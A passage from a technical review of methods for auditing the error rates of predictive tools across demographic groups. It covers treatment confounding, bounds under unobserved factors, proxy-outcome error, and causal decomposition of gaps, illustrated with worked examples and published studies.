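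The overall rate comes from weighting untreated people in all groups, so it is fairly precise. The two shares come from models:

P(A = a | Y^0 = 1, S = 0) = E[μ0(X, S) (1 − S) I(A = a)] / E[μ0(X, S) (1 − S)]

P(A = a | Y^0 = 1) = E[μ0(X) h(X, a)] / E[μ0(X)]

Here μ0(X, S) is the risk of a bad outcome among untreated people with the same covariates and flag, μ0(X) is the risk among untreated people with the same covariates, and h(X, a) is the probability that someone with covariates X belongs to group a. The first line adds up the predicted risks of the group's unflagged members and divides by the total predicted risk of all unflagged people. The second line does the same for everyone, flagged or not, but weights each person's risk by h(X, a) instead of counting only the group's members. Both risks are estimated from untreated people of every group, so a group with few or no recorded bad outcomes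 can still get an estimate.

The result can exceed 100% because the ratio of the two shares has no upper limit. The second line leaves out the flag, so it has the same weakness as the regression formula in the earlier paper.

In simulations with 200 people, the basic weighted estimator failed at least once in 500 repetitions for every group, because a cell required for the calculation was empty. The new estimators always produced a result, and their results varied less.

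### What the added assumption concedes

The risk models leave out group membership, which is valid only if Y^0 is independent of A given X, as the method assumes. In an audit by race, this assumption rules out in advance one of the main ways a tool can fail a group, which is that people with the same X may have different risks depending on their race.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients from a large group and 100 from a small one. Half of each group have a poor oxygen reading, and the tool flags exactly those patients. Without a transfer, 40% of the patients with a poor reading in each group would do badly. Among patients with a good reading, the figure would be 10% in the large group and 30% in the small one, perhaps because the sensor overstates the small group's oxygen levels.

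| | Would do badly | Missed by the tool | True cFNR | Estimated cFNR under the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 250 | 50 | 20% | 23% |
| Small group | 35 | 15 | 43% | 23% |

The two groups have the same records and flags, so the new method gives both the overall rate of 65/285, or 23%. It spreads the small group's extra bad outcomes across everyone with a good reading. More data would not reveal the error. The basic weighted estimator would be right on average, but its estimate for the small group would be noisy because that estimate depends on at most 35 bad outcomes.

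The method can still detect some gaps. If the tool flags members of the small group less often than others with the same records, because it uses race or information missing from the file, a larger share of the group goes unflagged and the group's estimated cFNR rises. But if the tool uses only the covariates in X, then under the assumption, group rates can differ only because the groups have different mixes of covariates, as in the example of older and younger patients.

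The assumption is more plausible when the records include the reasons one group does worse than another, such as earlier illnesses or crowded housing. Wastvedt and colleagues similarly decline to name a minimum group size because it would depend on how rich the covariates are. Violations did little harm in their simulations, but this cannot establish how badly the assumption fails at a particular hospital. An auditor can get some indication by computing the rates both ways for her larger groups. If the estimates for a group with plenty of data differ by more than chance would explain, the assumption or one of the models is probably wrong.

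### Five racial and ethnic groups

The second paper applied the method to the same COVID-19 model, with slightly different dates and exclusions. The data covered 3,649 patients in five groups: white (74.1%), Black or African American (13.9%), Hispanic or Latino (6.3%), Asian (4.2%) and American Indian or Alaska Native (1.5%, or about 55 people). Only 14 patients were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and the researchers placed them in the Asian group.

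To improve the estimates of group membership, the team also used the records of 8,449 patients of the same health system who had no matching positive test and risk score. These external data are useful because the function h(X, a) involves neither outcomes nor predictions. The method fits one model of group membership to the hospital data and another to the external data, and then combines them:

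h = α × (external model) + (1 − α) × (internal model)

It chooses the borrowing weight α that best predicts group membership, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual membership. If the two populations differ, α should fall towards zero.

In the hospital data, α was 0.004, so the external records had almost no influence. The external patients were a different population (only 59% were white and 11% were Asian), and their records lacked some of the covariates. The improvement over the basic estimator therefore came from the rewritten formula and the added assumption. In the simulations, borrowing external data also usually made little difference, although it slightly reduced bias in one scenario with 40 covariates.

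The paper reports the cFNR for each group:

| Group | Basic weighted estimator | New estimators |
|---|---|---|
| White | Fairly precise | Slightly more precise |
| Black or African American | Imprecise | Much more precise |
| Hispanic or Latino | Highly variable | Substantially different estimate |
| Asian | Highly variable | Substantially different estimate |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Estimate of 100%, no interval | Lower estimate, interval from 0 to 100% |

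The result for Black patients is the most useful. The basic estimator relied on only 11 untreated, unflagged patients who then had a bad outcome. The new interval is much narrower, but it is valid only if Black and white patients with the same records were at equal risk, and its width does not account for uncertainty about that assumption.

The basic estimator used fewer than ten such patients from each of the Hispanic and Asian groups. Its estimates may be off by chance, or the new estimates may be off because the assumption fails, and the data are too sparse to show which. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the interval covers every possible value, so it gives no information about how often the tool misses them. It is still better than the basic estimate of 100%, which a reader could mistake for a finding.

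The method requires a propensity model, two outcome models and up to two models of group membership, so an auditor has more chances to make a mistake. For small groups, *Size-Adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara et al., 2025) instead uses a Bayesian estimator whose uncertainty intervals are calibrated for any sample size. The estimator does not require the assumption that groups with the same records are alike, but it works with counts of people, so an auditor would have to extend it to weighted rates.

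None of these methods helps if the record of group membership is wrong or missing. The five-group analysis left out patients who had marked two or more races or "other", so it gives no error rates for them. *Fairness Estimation for Small and Intersecting Subgroups in Clinical Applications*, the University of Minnesota School of Public Health abstract for Wastvedt's 2024 doctoral presentation, notes that information on race or gender is missing or unreliable in many clinical settings, and lists this among the problems the dissertation addresses.

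## When treatment depended on something not in the data

When conditional ignorability fails because staff acted on something unrecorded, the weighted error rates are wrong, and collecting a larger sample or fitting a better propensity model will not reveal by how much. The records still rule out some values of the true error rates, and an analyst who can defend a limit on how much staff knew beyond what was recorded can rule out many more.

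### Which way the error goes

In group a of the worked example, doctors transferred 320 of the 400 patients with a poor oxygen reading and a flag. Of the 80 who stayed, 48 did badly, or 60%. Weighting assumes that 60% of the transferred patients would also have done badly if they had stayed. Suppose instead that the doctors could see who looked worst, and that the patients they transferred were 1.5 times as likely to do badly without a transfer as the patients they kept with the same reading and flag. Then 90% of the 320 would have done badly if they had stayed. The weighted rates would not change, because the records of the patients who stayed would be the same.

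The true cFPR is now 139/545, or 0.26, while weighting still gives 0.36. The true cFNR is 94/455, or 0.21, while weighting gives 0.24. As with the middle-aged patients earlier, weighting makes the tool look worse than it is, because it counts some correct flags as false alarms.

The bias reverses direction if the doctors' extra knowledge concerned only patients without a flag. If only the 130 unflagged patients whom they moved had 1.5 times the expected risk, the true cFPR is 0.37 and the true cFNR is 0.27, so the tool looks better than it is. When a doctor moves an unflagged patient who looks ill, the doctor has caught one of the tool's misses, but the data don't record it as a miss. An auditor can therefore learn the likely sign of the bias by asking staff when and why they overrule the tool.

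### Bounds with no assumption about treated people

Nobody knows how the 500 transferred patients in group a would have done without a transfer, but each would have done either well or badly. Of the 500 who stayed, 390 did well, 72 of whom were flagged, and 110 did badly, 52 of whom were not flagged. Of the 500 who were transferred, 370 were flagged and 130 were not.

The cFPR is lowest if every transferred patient with a flag would have done badly and every one without a flag would have done well. No false alarms then join the 72 on record, and 130 correctly unflagged patients join the 390. The other limits follow in the same way:

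- lowest cFPR = 72 / (390 + 130) = 72/520 = 0.14
- highest cFPR = (72 + 370) / (390 + 370) = 442/760 = 0.58
- lowest cFNR = 52 / (110 + 370) = 52/480 = 0.11
- highest cFNR = (52 + 130) / (110 + 130) = 182/240 = 0.76

Both lowest values would hold if the tool had been right about every transferred patient, and both highest values if it had been wrong about all of them. The weighted rates of 0.364 and 0.235 lie in between. Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for survey and labour data. The bounds require consistency but not ignorability or positivity, so they also hold where staff treat everyone with a flag. Oxygen readings cannot narrow them, because calculating the bounds separately for patients with good and poor readings and then combining the results gives the same totals.

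In group b, doctors transferred only a fifth of the patients, and the bounds are tighter: 0.31 to 0.46 for the cFPR and 0.17 to 0.44 for the cFNR. Group a's cFPR could be anywhere from 33 points lower than group b's to 28 points higher, so without further assumptions, the data do not show which group gets more false alarms.

### Limits on what staff could have known

Ignorability and the worst-case bounds are two extremes. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, fill the space between them. Their analyst states how far the untreated risk of treated people could differ from the risk of untreated people with the same records. In the notation used here, one version is:

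Γ_low × μ0 ≤ P(Y^0 = 1 | D = 1, A, X, S) ≤ Γ_high × μ0

Here μ0 is the risk among untreated people with the same A, X and S. Setting both limits to 1 gives ignorability, and very loose limits give the worst-case bounds. The analyst then finds the risks within the limits that make the error rate highest and lowest. This is harder than for a simple average because changing a risk changes both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. The paper solves it as a linear program.

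The worked example can be solved by hand. The cFPR is highest when transferred patients with a flag have the lowest risk allowed and those without a flag have the highest risk allowed.

| Risk of transferred patients, relative to similar patients who stayed | cFPR in a | cFPR in b | cFNR in a | cFNR in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 times | 0.31–0.40 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.19–0.28 | 0.22–0.25 |
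| 0.67 to 1.5 times | 0.24–0.43 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.16–0.33 | 0.21–0.27 |
| No limit | 0.14–0.58 | 0.31–0.46 | 0.11–0.76 | 0.17–0.44 |

Under the same limit on how much staff knew beyond the data, the error rates for group a are several times as uncertain as those for group b, because staff treated more of group a's members.

Older sensitivity models put the limit on the treatment decision instead of the outcome. One of the most common, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how far unrecorded facts could have changed a person's odds of treatment. A person's weight equals one plus her odds of treatment, so a patient in group a with a poor reading and a flag, whose odds were 4 to 1, had a weight of 5. If unrecorded facts could have multiplied or divided those odds by 1.5, her weight could be anything from 3.7 to 7. The 32 such patients who stayed and did well would then represent between 117 and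 224 people, instead of exactly 160.

Rambachan and colleagues argue that limits on how much unrecorded factors affected decisions are hard to judge when many people made those decisions. Whether someone ends up with a loan, for example, depends on the bank's offer and then on the applicant's acceptance. A doctor may also find it hard to say how much her impressions changed the odds that she would move a patient. It may be easier for her to say how much sicker the patients she moved were than the others. The choice between limiting decisions and limiting differences in outcomes is less important because the paper proves that several models that do the first also imply limits on the second.

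Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes with predictions instead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) does this because a lender that checks fairness only among the people it accepted can choose them so that the groups look alike even when the full groups differ. If the predictor is trained only on people with recorded outcomes, this amounts to outcome regression, and anything the decision-maker knew that is not in the data biases it in the same way.

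### A credit score and its breakdown level

Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, submitted between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The bank can't observe whether the other applicants would have defaulted. Some applicants may have turned the bank down because they had a better offer elsewhere, and the bank's data may not include that offer. The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were between 1 and Γ times as likely to default as similar applicants with one.

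The researchers trained a credit-scoring model on the loans the bank had made, and compared its accuracy for applicants with incomes below and above the median. With Γ at 1, its mean squared error was 0.169 for the lower-income applicants and 0.136 for the higher-income ones. The ranges of possible error for the two groups did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69, which the researchers call the breakdown level. Anyone who thinks the disparity is an artefact of missing outcomes has to argue that applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants who got them.

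The disparity depended on the measure. The researchers compared the areas under the groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff and so are closer to cFPR and cFNR than squared error is. With Γ at 1, the area was 0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher ones. With Γ at 1.25, the ranges were 0.581 to 0.654 and 0.567 to 0.653, which overlap almost entirely. This does not prove that the score works equally well for both groups, since ranges this wide allow a gap of several points in either direction. The squared errors are large for such a rare outcome, since predicting a 2% risk for every borrower would give an error of about 0.02. The gap in squared error between income groups may therefore have more to do with how the score scaled its probabilities than with how well it ranked applicants.

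### How strong a hidden factor is plausible

A breakdown level is useful only if we have some idea of how strong a hidden factor could be. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, use a recorded factor as the benchmark. They audited decisions rather than a tool, and asked what share of each racial group received the drug Paxlovid among COVID-19 patients who would have died without it. This share is the opportunity rate from the earlier tutoring example.

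The Paxlovid audit had data from before the drug existed, which most audits lack. Those data show how often patients with given records die untreated. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without a drug and doctors treat 50. Even if those 50 include all 10 who would survive without it, they include at least 40 who would die. The treatment rate among patients who need the drug is therefore between 40/90 and 50/90, or 44% to 56%, whatever the doctors knew.

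The study used a database of 18.4 million patients from 76 US data centres, 7.1 million of them with confirmed COVID-19, and analysed outpatients who were eligible for the drug. With no limit on how much hidden factors could affect treatment, the bounds were useless because deaths were much rarer than prescriptions. The researchers then assumed that, among patients with the same records, the chance of treatment differed by a factor of at most γ between those who would die untreated and those who would survive untreated. Among patients who would have died untreated, Black patients had a lower treatment rate than White patients at any γ up to 1.11, and a lower rate than Asian patients at any γ up to 1.21.

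As a benchmark, the researchers removed diabetes from the records and measured how much it changed the chance of treatment among otherwise similar patients. The change was at most a factor of 1.09, so a single hidden factor no more influential than diabetes cannot explain the disparities. The margin is thin for Black and White patients, though. A doctor's impression of how frail or breathless a patient is could easily affect treatment more than one diagnosis does, and several weak hidden factors could add up to a strong one. On the other hand, the bounds are pessimistic because they allow hidden factors to work in opposite directions in the two groups.

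Data from before a treatment existed would help an audit of error rates even more. Everyone's recorded outcome in those data is their Y^0, so an auditor could run the tool on the old records and compute cFPR and cFNR directly, with no assumption about how staff choose whom to treat. She would have to assume that patients and their risks had not changed since. Such data exist for a new drug, but rarely for long-standing decisions such as whether to jail a defendant or visit a family.

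### Comparing two tools

An agency can sometimes tell whether a new tool would do better than its current practice even when it can't determine the error rate of either. Suppose a hospital has transferred 100 patients and two tools agree about 80 of them. Each tool could be right about any number of the 100, so considering the tools separately shows only that the difference between them is between −100 and 100. But the 80 patients the tools agree about count the same for both, so the true difference must be between −20 and 20. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, use this cancellation to compare algorithms with human decisions. They prove that it narrows the range for differences in accuracy and false positive rates, but not in precision.

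The cancellation is no help in comparing one tool across groups, since the groups have no members in common.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether another rule would misclassify fewer people in each of two groups without widening the gap between the groups in how many people it flags. They assume that the current rule was right about everyone whose outcome is missing, the same assumption that gave the lowest error rates in group a. This is the hardest case for any alternative rule, because every time it classifies one of these people differently, that counts as a mistake. The alternative must more than make up for these mistakes among people with recorded outcomes. If it still misclassifies fewer people in both groups, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. The paper gives a method for finding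 the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement.

The result could matter in discrimination disputes, where one question under US employment law is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The theorem measures fairness by the share of people flagged, and the data record whether each person was flagged. It does not cover equality of cFPR and cFNR, which also depends on the missing outcomes. The researchers say that software and applications to real data are still in development.

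### Cases assigned to judges or doctors by chance

Courts often assign cases to judges at random. Each judge may base her decisions on things she sees in the courtroom that aren't in the data, but her defendants are similar on average to other judges' defendants. Bounds that hold for one judge's defendants therefore hold for all defendants. The most lenient judge gives the tightest bounds because she leaves the fewest outcomes unobserved.

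In an invented example, two judges each get 200 defendants, and a tool flags 100 of each judge's defendants. The bad outcome is a new offence, and the treatment is detention.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged defendants detained | 10 | 60 |
| Unflagged defendants detained | 0 | 20 |
| Flagged, released, no new offence | 40 | 25 |
| Unflagged, released, no new offence | 80 | 66 |
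| Bounds on the cFPR | 33% to 38% | 23% to 56% |

Apart from sampling error, the cFPR for all defendants must lie between 33% and 38%. Weighting could not guarantee this, because the strict judge may have detained people for reasons she never wrote down.

Rambachan and colleagues build this reasoning into their framework as another way to set limits on hidden knowledge. A related technique, contraction, starts with the cases the most lenient judge released. It removes those the algorithm ranks riskiest until the share released matches a stricter judge's, then compares the remaining defendants' offense rate with the rate under the stricter judge. Other researchers extrapolate from judges with different release rates to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This gives a single number instead of a range, but it depends on the extrapolation being accurate.

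The method requires cases to be assigned to judges at random, at least among cases with the same recorded facts. It also requires the judge to affect the outcome only through the treatment decision. If a lenient judge also orders closer supervision of the people she releases, their outcomes no longer match what the strict judge's defendants would have done if released. Hospitals have looser equivalents, such as the shift or day on which a patient arrives, but these are riskier because a weekend patient who stays on the ward may also get worse care there.

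In an audit by group, a judge may see only a few defendants from a small group, which makes her bounds for that group noisy. Taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across many judges then tends to pick limits that are extreme by chance, which makes the range too narrow. A judge may also be lenient towards one group and strict with another, in which case the bounds for the second group stay wide.

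### When the recorded outcome is a stand-in

Even a complete record of untreated outcomes may measure the wrong thing. A hospital that counts readmissions may miss patients who go back to a different hospital, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of an offence. Suppose the records miss a fraction β of bad outcomes and wrongly show one for a fraction α of people who did well. The recorded rate is then:

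recorded rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives (recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β). In group a, weighting estimates that 260 of the 500 flagged patients and 80 of the 500 unflagged ones would do badly without a transfer. If α is 0 and β is 0.2, the true numbers are 325 and 100. The cFNR stays at 0.235, because the records omit a fifth of the bad outcomes among flagged and unflagged patients alike, but the cFPR falls from 0.364 to 175/575, or 0.304. If group b's records omit no bad outcomes, its true cFPR is 0.364, so the two groups' true rates differ by six points even though their recorded rates are equal.

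A stand-in for the true outcome can mislead even if it is equally good for both groups. For example, a tool might have a cFPR and a cFNR of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, where 200 people in the first group and 500 in the second would do badly untreated. If the records miss a fifth of the bad outcomes in each group, those cases are recorded as good outcomes, and the tool flagged most of them. The recorded cFPR is then 23% in the first group and 30% in the second.

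Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, examine a different criterion, under which a given score must mean the same risk in every group. If a stand-in results from the true outcome and its errors are unrelated to group, a tool that violates this criterion on the stand-in also violates it on the true outcome. A tool that meets the criterion on the stand-in may still violate it on the true outcome, because noise can hide a violation. The first result does not hold for equal error rates, as the two groups of 1,000 show. If the stand-in's errors do depend on group, fitting the model more closely to each group can make it less fair on the true outcome.

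### Stand-ins that treatment changes

Treatment can alter the stand-in for an outcome as well as the outcome itself. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from a 2019 audit of an algorithm that selected patients for a care programme by predicting their cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Using a synthetic copy of the data, they compared high cost with a high number of active chronic conditions. Cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of low-need patients outside the programme and 64% of those inside it. It missed 39% of high-need patients outside the programme and 13% of those inside.

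Closer supervision probably raises the costs of enrolled patients, but only 452 of the 48,784 patients were enrolled, and they were not selected at random. A weighted audit of cFPR and cFNR needs only the figures for patients who were not enrolled. Pooling them with the figures for enrolled patients makes little difference when 99% of patients are untreated, but a large difference when half are.

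The paper also develops a method of training models that uses inverse propensity weights to correct for the choice of treatment and the error rates α and β to correct for errors in the stand-in outcome. In one simulation with 60,000 people, the records missed 40% of bad outcomes among the untreated.

| Model | Accuracy in predicting the true Y^0 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 54% |
| Correct outcomes, treatment ignored | 62% |
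| Treatment handled, stand-in uncorrected | 51% |
| Both corrected, error rates known | 74% |
| Both corrected, error rates estimated | 69% |
| Trained on the true Y^0 | 77% |

When the error rates α and β were both 0.2, accounting for treatment alone was enough and gave 75% accuracy, because errors that are equally common in both directions do not change the best cutoff.

In practice, α and β are hard to find, but Guerdan and colleagues show that two outside facts are enough. If some patients are certain to do well, the rate of recorded bad outcomes among them is α. If some are certain to do badly, the rate of recorded good outcomes among them is β. The overall rate of the true outcome can replace either fact. The researchers tested the method on data from 12,994 people in a lottery for health insurance in Oregon. Assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome gave poor results,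 because the highest estimated risk was only about 0.85. Combining the overall rate with a group at no risk worked well. The method also assumes that α and β are the same for everyone with the same treatment, which they acknowledge can be unreasonable, including for the care programme.

The correction for missed outcomes assumes ignorability, so if treatment also depended on something not in the data, an audit has to allow for both problems. When transferred patients' risk could be 0.8 to 1.25 times that of similar patients who stayed, group a's cFPR was between 0.31 and 0.40. If the records also miss a fifth of bad outcomes, the range becomes 0.22 to 0.37. It is wider because the correction divides every uncertain count of bad outcomes by 0.8.

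## When the attribute itself is treated as the cause

If an audit finds that a tool really has a higher cFPR in one group than in another, the weighted rates show the size of the gap but not how it arose. The tool may use group membership itself, something that membership has affected (such as a criminal record), or something that merely differs between the groups (such as age). Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, divide a gap in error rates among these three sources by considering how the tool would have classified a person if her attribute had been different.

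Some work that treats the attribute as the cause also calls its measures counterfactual error rates, although treatment plays no part in them. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) encounter the same overlap of names in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, where they describe a measure by Coston and colleagues as "a very different notion" from their own. Nobody randomises group membership, which is the central difficulty when the attribute is the cause under study.

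### Three tools with the same gap

The running example in the 2018 paper is COMPAS. Race (A) may affect a defendant's prior convictions (W), and both may affect whether she reoffends (Y). Age and sex (Z) may also affect reoffending, and they are associated with race for unknown reasons. Earlier sections included both W and Z in X.

In an extreme version, every Black defendant has a prior conviction and Z = 1, while every white defendant has no prior conviction and Z = 0. One tool flags defendants who are Black, a second flags those with a prior conviction, and a third flags those with Z = 1. All three flag every Black defendant and no white defendant, so each has a gap in false positive rates of 1.

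The first tool discriminates directly, the second penalises a record that race has influenced, and the third uses a trait that is correlated with race but not caused by it. An auditor who sees only flags, outcomes and group membership cannot tell the three tools apart.

### Direct, indirect and spurious error rates

Let group 0 be white defendants and group 1 Black defendants. S(a) is the flag a person would get if her attribute were a, and W(a) is the record she would then have. S(1, W(0)) is the flag she would get if the tool received A = 1 together with the record she would have had with A = 0. For false positives, the three rates for a change from 0 to 1 are:

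direct(0→1) = P(S(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) − P(S(0) = 1 | A = a, Y = 0)

indirect(0→1) = P(S(0, W(1)) = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) − P(S(0) = 1 | A = a, Y = 0)

spurious(0→1) = P(S(0) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) − P(S(0) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

The direct rate measures how a white defendant's flag would change if the tool received "Black" as her race and everything else stayed the same. For the indirect rate, the race input stays "white" but her record becomes what it would have been if she were Black. The spurious rate compares Black and white defendants as if all of them were white, so any remaining difference must come from things that race did not cause. Each "rate" is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative. For false negatives, S = 0 and Y = 1 replace S = 1 and Y = 0. The published definitions also hold the outcome fixed by intervention, which matters only if the outcome affects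 one of the tool's inputs.

An invented example shows how the pieces add up to a gap.

| Defendants who do not reoffend | Flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants as they are | S(0) | 20% |
| The same people, with "Black" as the race input | S(1, W(0)) | 25% |
| The same people, also with the records they would have had if Black | S(1) | 30% |
| Black defendants as they are | S(1) | 40% |

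The gap of 20 points consists of 5 direct, 5 indirect and 10 spurious points. Zhang and Bareinboim's general formula is:

FPR(1) − FPR(0) = direct(0→1) − indirect(1→0) − spurious(1→0)

Here the direct and indirect rates are those of group 0. The formula subtracts the last two rates because they are measured in the reverse direction, from 1 to 0. In the example, they are −5 and −10 points. The formula holds for any tool and any causal model because the intermediate terms cancel.

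However, the split depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a tool flags people only if they are Black and have a prior conviction, and race alone determines convictions. If the analyst changes the race input first, the outcome doesn't change until she also changes the record, so the whole gap counts as indirect. If she changes the record first, the whole gap counts as direct. The accompanying technical report lists four such formulas, all valid.

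Sorting people by their outcome can also create a spurious gap. Suppose each group has 100 young and 100 old defendants, so race and age are unrelated. In group 0, 40% of the young and 10% of the old reoffend, and in group 1, 70% and 20% do. Among those who don't reoffend, 40% of group 0 and 27% of group 1 are young. A tool that flags all young defendants and no old ones therefore has a false positive rate 13 points lower in group 1, and the entire gap is spurious.

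### The explanation criterion

The first and last rows of the example table come directly from the data. The second is also easy to get if the analyst can run the tool, because she only has to change the race input on white defendants' files. The third row is hard, because nobody knows what records white defendants would have had if they had been Black.

Zhang and Bareinboim estimate it from the records of Black defendants who match on a set of covariates, C. Their explanation criterion states when this works, given a causal diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effect:

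1. C includes every input of the tool that neither the attribute nor the outcome affects.
2. C leaves out anything on a causal path from the attribute or the outcome to the tool's other inputs, and anything that results from such a variable.
3. C blocks every non-causal path, such as one through a shared cause, between the attribute or outcome and those other inputs.

The third condition does the work that randomisation would do. If it holds, Black and white defendants with the same C differ in their records only because of race. Writing f(a, w, z) for the probability that the tool flags someone with those inputs, the three parts of the gap are sums over all values of w and c:

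direct part = Σ [f(1, w, z) − f(0, w, z)] × P(w | A = 0, c, Y = 0) × P(c | A = 0, Y = 0)

indirect part = Σ f(1, w, z) × [P(w | A = 1, c, Y = 0) − P(w | A = 0, c, Y = 0)] × P(c | A = 0, Y = 0)

spurious part = Σ f(1, w, z) × P(w | A = 1, c, Y = 0) × [P(c | A = 1, Y = 0) − P(c | A = 0, Y = 0)]

The first line changes only the race input, the second only the records, and the third only the covariates. The three terms add up to the gap, with the minus signs of the earlier formula already included. The paper presents the last two terms as the indirect and spurious rates from 0 to 1, but they equal the negatives of the corresponding rates from 1 to 0.

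### What the weights represent

Summing over every combination of w and c is impractical when there are many, so Zhang and Bareinboim also offer an inverse propensity weighting estimator. To find the third row of the table, an analyst takes the Black defendants who did not reoffend and gives each of them a weight proportional to:

P(A = 0 | C, Y = 0) / P(A = 1 | C, Y = 0)

Suppose the tool's inputs are race, age and an officer's rating of the defendant, and that the rating neither affects reoffending nor shares an unrecorded cause with it. Among those who did not reoffend, there are 200 young and 200 old Black defendants, and 100 young and 300 old white ones. Each young Black defendant gets a weight of 100/200 = 0.5, and each old one gets 300/200 = 1.5. The tool flags 120 of the young Black defendants and 40 of the old ones, or 40% of the 400. After weighting, the flagged defendants count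 as 60 + 60 = 120 out of 400, which is the 30% in the third row.

| | Treatment-based rates | Attribute-based rates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the weights | Treatment, given A, X and S | Group membership, given C and Y |
| People who receive weights | Untreated members of a group | Members of one group with a given recorded outcome |
| People they represent | Everyone in their own group | Members of the other group |
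| What is missing | Y^0 of treated people | The flag under another attribute |

The second method does not use the treatment D. Its estimator is consistent if the model of group membership has the right form. The printed formula for the indirect rate divides by the wrong group's probability in both terms, so the lemma in the technical report is a better starting point for implementation.

The criterion excludes many useful tools. Prior convictions affect whether a defendant reoffends, and no set C can block the direct link between the two. Sorting people by outcome therefore distorts any comparison of their records. The same problem rules out every tool that uses a variable that is both affected by race and a cause of the outcome, and such variables are often among the best predictors.

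A tool that uses only race, age and sex meets the criterion, with age and sex as C. But race affects neither age nor sex, so the tool's indirect rate is zero, and an analyst can find the other two rates without weights, by rerunning the tool on altered files.

### Results on simulated data and on COMPAS

In a simulation with binary variables, Zhang and Bareinboim trained one classifier without constraints and a second whose gap in false positive rates had to be half as large. The gap shrank from −0.476 to −0.238 with no loss of accuracy, but its direct part grew from 0.381 to 0.620. The indirect and spurious parts had the opposite sign, so the increase in direct discrimination offset more of them. The researchers then trained a third classifier, halving each part separately. It had the same overall gap as the second, a direct part of 0.191, and an accuracy of 90.1%, compared with 90.4% for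 the other two.

The second experiment used the records ProPublica collected on Black and white defendants. The researchers trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending rather than analysing the COMPAS score itself. They set a tolerance of 0.01 for whichever gap they constrained.

| Constraint | Uses prior convictions | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
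| None | Yes | 74.6% | −0.077 | Not estimated |
| On the overall gap | Yes | 73.7% | −0.005 | Not estimated |
| None | No | | | −0.066 |
| On the overall gap | No | | | 0.015 |
| On the direct part | No | 72.1% | | −0.001 |

The evidence here is weaker than in the simulation because constraining the overall gap also removed most of the direct discrimination, reducing the direct part from 0.066 to 0.015 in magnitude. The negative signs are puzzling because, by the paper's definition, they mean that white defendants had more false positives, the opposite of what ProPublica found for the COMPAS score. The paper does not comment on this.

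The researchers did not estimate the direct part for the two classifiers that use prior convictions, because these fail the explanation criterion. But the direct part for white defendants does not depend on the criterion. Their actual records are the records they have as white defendants, so the researchers could have estimated it by changing the race input and rerunning the classifier.

The technical report also compares these measures with the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, which considers all causal paths from the attribute together. In a simulation, a classifier nearly satisfied that standard because the direct and indirect parts of the difference in its true positive rates, −0.102 and 0.096, almost cancelled.

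### Whether race or sex can be a cause

The definitions assume that "had she been Black" has a definite meaning. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, list the requirements for causal inference when the attribute is the treatment. One is that the treatment has a single version, which they consider generally satisfied because race and gender are intrinsic to a person.

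In an appendix to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out that a child's race at birth in America is associated with her parents' education, income and neighbourhood, so it is unclear whether a counterfactual that changes her race should change these too. On a constructivist view, which they call the most popular in the social sciences, racial categories are a social reality bound up with historical differences in resources. Changing someone's race while keeping her family's wealth and neighbourhood fixed then removes much of what race is. On an essentialist view, race is separate from these circumstances, but they still differ by race and affect almost everything later in life, so Black and white people are not comparable in the way that randomised groups are.

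Adding the parents' race to the diagram does not help, because their race is associated with the same circumstances one generation earlier. Fawkes and colleagues cite philosophers and legal scholars who go further and question whether the causal framework suits race at all.

These objections do not affect the three rates equally. To find the direct rate, an analyst only has to change one of the tool's inputs, while the indirect rate requires her to know what a person's criminal record would have been had they grown up as a member of another race. But a tool that never receives race has a direct rate of zero, even if it relies on a close substitute such as a postcode.

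### People who reached the data

The comparison with a randomised trial seems more plausible for sex, which is close to random at birth in the general population, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that it fails once the data cover only some people. Their example is a tool for law school admissions, trained on people who had already attended. The usual causal models in the fairness literature assume that the attribute shares no cause with other variables and that all unrecorded influences are independent of one another. Together these assumptions imply ignorability with respect to the attribute, meaning that if the men who applied had been born female, they would as a group look just like the women who applied.

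This assumption is hard to believe. Most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have no grades to compare. The assumption can also lead to unfair treatment. An applicant whose disability halves the time she can study, but who still earns grades good enough to apply, would probably have been exceptional without the disability. The model treats her like an average applicant who has no disability.

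Fawkes and colleagues identify three situations in which ignorability survives selection into the data:

- Nobody is left out, as in a census.
- Selection does not depend on the attribute and the covariates in a way that connects them, as in a random sample.
- The effects of selection happen to cancel exactly.

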